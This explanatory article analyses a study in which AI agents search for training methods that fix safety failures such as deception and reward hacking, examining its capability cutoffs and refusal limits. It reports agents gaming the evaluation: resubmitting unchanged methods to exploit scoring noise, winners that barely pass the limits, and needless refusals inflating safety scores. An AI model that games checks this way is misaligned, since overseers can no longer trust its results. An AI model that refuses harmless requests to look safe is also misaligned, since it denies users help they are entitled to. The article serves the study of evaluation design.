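Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to write a method but could not run or revise it. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea.

Anthropic illustrates the result with deception, where the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The agents' average includes only the winning methods from several runs, in which they tried well over a hundred, while the researchers' average includes all six of their ideas. Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of the best human one.

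Feedback from scored attempts may explain much of the agents' lead over humans. On the four failures where a human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours of scored attempts to beat the best human idea. The humans had no scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find. Agents cost about $4 an hour in model calls, compared with $150 for a researcher.

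### A pass mark for side effects

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at other tasks, so Chen and colleagues apply a cutoff. Each trained model answers 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school maths problems and 200 prompts that test instruction-following. A method fails, however high its safety score, if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three sets lies entirely below the untrained model's.

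A pass mark suits this purpose because some losses should disqualify a model no matter how much its safety score improves. If the developer subtracted a penalty from the safety score instead, a large enough gain in honesty could outweigh the penalty for a model that no longer follows instructions.

The limit was loose, though. Two intervals separate only when the measured drop exceeds the sum of their half-widths. For scores near $p$ on $n$ questions, that is about

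$$2 \times 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $n = 200$, a method can lose 12.7 percentage points and still pass. The check would need about 3,600 questions to reject a measured drop of 3 points. Chen and colleagues put the actual tolerance at roughly 11 to 13 points and say the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller change.

The winning methods used much of that allowance. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten, and with five they fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered maths scores by 10 points. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", which is too strong. Chen and colleagues write in the web version that the methods "largely" preserve capability, which is closer to their data.

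If a reward only requires capability losses to stay within a limit, the agent has no reason to reduce losses inside that limit. Suppose two methods both meet the limit. One closes 60% of the safety gap and lowers capability by 11 points, while the other closes 58% and lowers it by 2. With the limit alone, the agent picks the first. If the developer also subtracts 0.01 for each point lost, the first scores 0.49 and the second 0.56, so the agent picks the second. Combining a firm limit with a small graded penalty would rule out large losses and discourage smaller ones, but Chen and colleagues don't report trying this.

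Release decisions may need a limit on the failure rate itself. If a model behaves badly in 40% of test cases and a method closes 82% of the gap to zero, the model still behaves badly in 7.2% of cases. That is excellent progress in a search for better methods, but it could be unacceptable in a product. The benchmarks are also too small to enforce a strict limit on rare and serious failures. A model that passes all 200 questions could still have a true failure rate as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

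### Methods that sit on the limit

The easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single jailbreak benchmark, methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that didn't. When safety scores rise with refusals of harmless requests, the highest-scoring permitted method is one that reaches the limit on such refusals.

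In a week-long search on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, twelve agents worked on ten kinds of harm at once. A judge also rated needless refusal from 1 (none) to 10. A submission failed if the lower end of the 95% interval for its refusal rating was above 1.024, the upper end of the untrained model's interval.

| Submission | Safety score | Refusal rating | 95% interval | Verdict |
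|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accepted | 21.61 | 1.047 | 1.024–1.071 | Pass |
| Highest-scoring | 48.02 | 1.871 | 1.719–2.028 | Fail |

The accepted winner's rating is above the limit of 1.024, and it passed only because its interval just reached that limit. Every submission that scored between these two failed the same check. In a parallel search on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winner met the limit by a margin of 0.001.

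The accepted winner's extra refusals were minor in absolute terms. Its rating is 0.036 higher than the untrained model's, which over 548 conversations is equivalent to about five going from a rating of 1 to a rating of 5 (over-cautious). The same calculation gives nearly 120 conversations for the rejected submission, so the limit prevented a serious loss.

The risk is greater when the limit is close to a level of harm that matters. Suppose a developer accepts a measured drop in capability of up to 10 points, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 3 points. A method whose true drop is 12 points passes 25% of the time. If agents submit 20 variants with the same true drop, at least one will almost certainly pass, and the search will favour it if the larger drop brings a higher safety score. This can happen without the agents intending it, although some did try to exploit noise. Chen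 and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and two thirds of those were unchanged methods resubmitted in the hope of a better score.

As with lucky seeds, retesting the winner once on new questions and hiding the result from the agents would help more than tightening the limit to 7 points.
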